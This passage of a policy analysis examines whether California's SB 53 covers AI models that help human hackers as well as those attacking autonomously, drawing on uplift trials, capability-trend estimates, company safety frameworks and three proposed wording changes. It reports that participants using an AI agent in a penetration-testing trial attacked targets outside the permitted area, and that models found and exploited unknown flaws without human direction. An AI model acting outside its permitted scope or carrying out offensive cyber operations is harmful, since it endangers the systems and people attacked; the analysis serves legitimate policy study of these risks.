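In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had the higher score. The agent alone outscored the average person using it, but only because it found many weaknesses in the outer part of the network, and it never got a foothold inside. People working with the agent got inside far more often than people working alone. But the highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

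The participants intervened 1,131 times, or about seven times an hour each. In 48 percent of these interventions they told the agent what to do next, and in only 17 percent they approved something it had proposed. This is surely meaningful supervision by SB 53's standard, so the cyber entry would not cover criminals who attacked a real network in the same way. Attacks of this kind also got furthest in the experiment.

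Human supervision did not keep the agent within bounds either. Fifteen of the 20 people with the agent attacked targets outside the permitted area, compared with two of the 20 without it. Four people accounted for 87 percent of those actions, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded those four. The testers had agreed to rules against such attacks, whereas criminals have no such rules.

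The comparison has a weakness, because the researchers ran the agent alone only once. Another run, or a stronger model, might have got inside.

### What models can do without help

AISI measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself by the time a human expert would need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. At the new rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the old rate. Newer models then exceeded the revised projection.

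Other results also show that AI models are getting better at hacking. AISI found that models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent in 2025, according to the technology news site DIGIT. On a set of capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited unknown flaws without human direction in every major operating system and web browser, including one flaw that was 27 years old.

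RAND then gave its own challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and people intervened only to deal with frozen programs. A few months earlier, participants with eight hours and a chatbot had almost never solved the harder challenges.

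OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra fits this trend, although the company had concluded only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability OpenAI defines.

These tests mostly measure attacks on systems that no one is actively defending. Sperisen and colleagues called for tests against active defenders, who might notice an intruder and cut it off. So the scores don't estimate how often a model would succeed against a well-run company, although the Hugging Face intrusion shows that success against a real company is possible.

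### Would a test of one ability catch the other?

If a model can carry out an attack from one plain instruction, it can help anyone who can type that instruction. A highly autonomous model therefore gives novices a great deal of uplift, unless safeguards stop them. RAND's two studies fit this well. Chatbots that could only advise made little measurable difference, while agents that could do the work made it possible for people with no training to solve the same challenges.

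A model that fails alone can still help a person. The agent of Yu and colleagues did not enter the internal network by itself, but 13 of the 20 people using it got in. A test of whether the agent could get in alone would have been reassuring. A test based on the total score would have been more alarming, since the agent did very well on that measure. Whether an evaluation of autonomy detects uplift therefore depends on what the company chooses to measure. It is most likely to miss help to experts, who may need a model for only one difficult step.

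AI models' abilities to carry out attacks autonomously and to help human hackers have probably risen together since 2025, but none of these studies measured both across a range of models, so the relationship is uncertain. As models become more autonomous, SB 53's narrow wording should matter less for pre-release assessments, but just as much for incident reports.

### What companies already assess

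Defenders of the narrow wording could reply that the largest companies assess help to hackers without being told to. For at least two of them this is true. Their published thresholds cover both uplift and autonomy:

| Document | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | High | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
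| | Critical | Develops working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or carries out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal" |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Tier 2 | Gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing the same bottlenecks |
| | Tier 3 | Meets the same description as Critical |
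| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add to the expected harm at a severe scale |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's own policy and concerns harm on a scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. To comply with the law, OpenAI also wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses SB 53's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Even the lowest cyber level in this second framework, Tier 1, includes models that may give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" using known methods.

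Google DeepMind's threshold is the most clearly about uplift, because it compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. The April 2026 wording drops the tenfold saving that the 2025 version specified. A model that reaches the threshold may still be acceptable to release if rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, because the company would then be adding little risk. This reasoning is sensible for one company, but if every company follows it, the most careless one sets the standard for all of them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

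The thresholds in the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks. The company has since revised the policy to at least version 3.3, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which has tiers for judging models. It published the framework shortly before SB 53 took effect and uses it to comply with the law.

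### Can California hold companies to these thresholds?

It is debatable whether SB 53 requires a company to keep promises about risks outside the statutory definition, and both sides can cite OpenAI's document.

OpenAI says the *Frontier Governance Framework* is its frontier AI framework under California's SB 53. The document is also the public summary that the EU code calls for, and its description of cyber risk follows the European text almost word for word. It lists murder, assault, extortion and theft by an autonomous model under "loss of control", as SB 53 might suggest, but it leaves cyberattacks under cyber risk, which has no condition about human oversight.

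Suppose OpenAI stopped testing whether its models gave small criminal groups substantial uplift. California could sue, arguing that the company had named the whole document as its framework and so had to comply with all of it. OpenAI could answer that, for California's purposes, the document covers only catastrophic risks "as defined under the TFAIA", meaning SB 53, and that the rest is there for EU regulators. California has the better argument for tests of whether a model can automate a whole attack, because such a model might also attack without supervision. OpenAI's answer is much stronger for tests that cover only advice or tools.

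Even if the whole document is binding, its wording leaves the company a lot of discretion. California could show fairly easily that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but it would struggle to show that a company was wrong to call some amount of uplift less than "substantial".

Anthropic separates its scaling policy from its legal compliance documents more clearly. In a footnote to the policy, it says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, not a statutory one, and that separate documents deal with laws such as SB 53. California would therefore have little basis for enforcing the scaling policy under SB 53, but it can enforce the compliance framework, at least where the framework concerns catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Whether California could enforce Google DeepMind's threshold depends largely on whether Google has adopted the document containing it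 as its framework under the law.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a developer can also drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The developer must justify the change, but SB 53 sets no standard for the justification. Anthropic wrote, accurately, that the law keeps companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly", but they may still do so openly.

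The voluntary assessments are useful, and they weaken the claim that SB 53 leaves the public with no information about AI help to hackers. They also weaken the objection that a legal duty to measure this help would be a burden. If the largest companies already measure it, a law requiring them to do so would add little work and would mainly affect a company that wanted to stop. The assessments do not, however, create a duty to report an attack in which people directed the model.

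### Three ways to change the wording

California could restore the word "assist", so that the definition again covers a model that conducts or assists in a cyberattack. The definition would then cover all six hypothetical attacks tested earlier. It would still exclude trivial help, because it requires a material contribution.

Counting help to human hackers would make the law vaguer. Almost any good coding model can assist in some cyberattack, so companies would have to decide which kinds of help were worth assessing. After a very large attack, a developer might also have to find out whether its model had contributed, which can be hard when attackers divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, as GTG-1002 did. A cautious company might also refuse more requests from legitimate security testers, although SB 53 would not require it to.

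The second option is to count "expert-level assistance" in a cyberattack, as the law already does for weapons. This would cover a model that finds unknown flaws or writes code to attack a power grid, and it would address the Chamber's complaint about ordinary software. Companies and courts will have to work out what "expert-level" means in any case, and New York and Illinois use the phrase too.

A rule that counted only expert-level help would miss basic help that still makes a difference. In RAND's trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, where AI seems to have given them elementary skills and the motivation to continue. Such help need not be expert-level. Writing a million convincing emails or sorting stolen files faster than any human team could is not expert work either. A developer could argue that speed and volume, the main gains the NCSC saw in the attacks of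 autumn 2026, are not expertise.

The third option is to count harm that would have been much harder to cause without the model, as the earliest version of SB 1047 did. This test comes closest to what matters because it doesn't depend on what form the help took or who was supervising. It would cover simple guidance to a novice if it made the attack possible.

It also takes the longest to apply. RAND's trial took about five months, and within a month of publishing the results, RAND reported that newer agents could solve all the same challenges. If a company had to wait for such a trial before each release, the results would often be out of date. Companies could use quicker tests, such as testing the agent alone, but those can miss what a person adds.

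The result also depends on what the attacker is assumed to have without the model. Compared with other AI models, a frontier model may seem to add little, because criminals can already get a lot of help from a cheap one like the DeepSeek model in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. If the comparison is with no AI at all, nearly every capable model will meet the test, which will then no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. After an attack, someone would also have to establish what a gang or a foreign state could have done without the model.

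Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), proposed in June, would require developers to test every covered model for four risks, including "offensive cyber operations", whether or not a human oversees the model. But it also recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, and its duty to report realised harm depends on that definition. It would therefore produce more information about help to hackers before an attack without requiring a report afterwards. Arnold and Llerena's proposal would instead widen incident reporting without changing the definition.

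Restoring "assist" looks like the best of the three changes for a law that only requires companies to provide information. Its main fault is that it covers too much, which under SB 53 would mostly mean extra paperwork. If California gave itself the power to shut down dangerous models, as it recommended in November 2026, and that power depended on the same definition, the narrower "expert-level assistance" would be safer, because a vague word could put a useful model at risk of being shut down.
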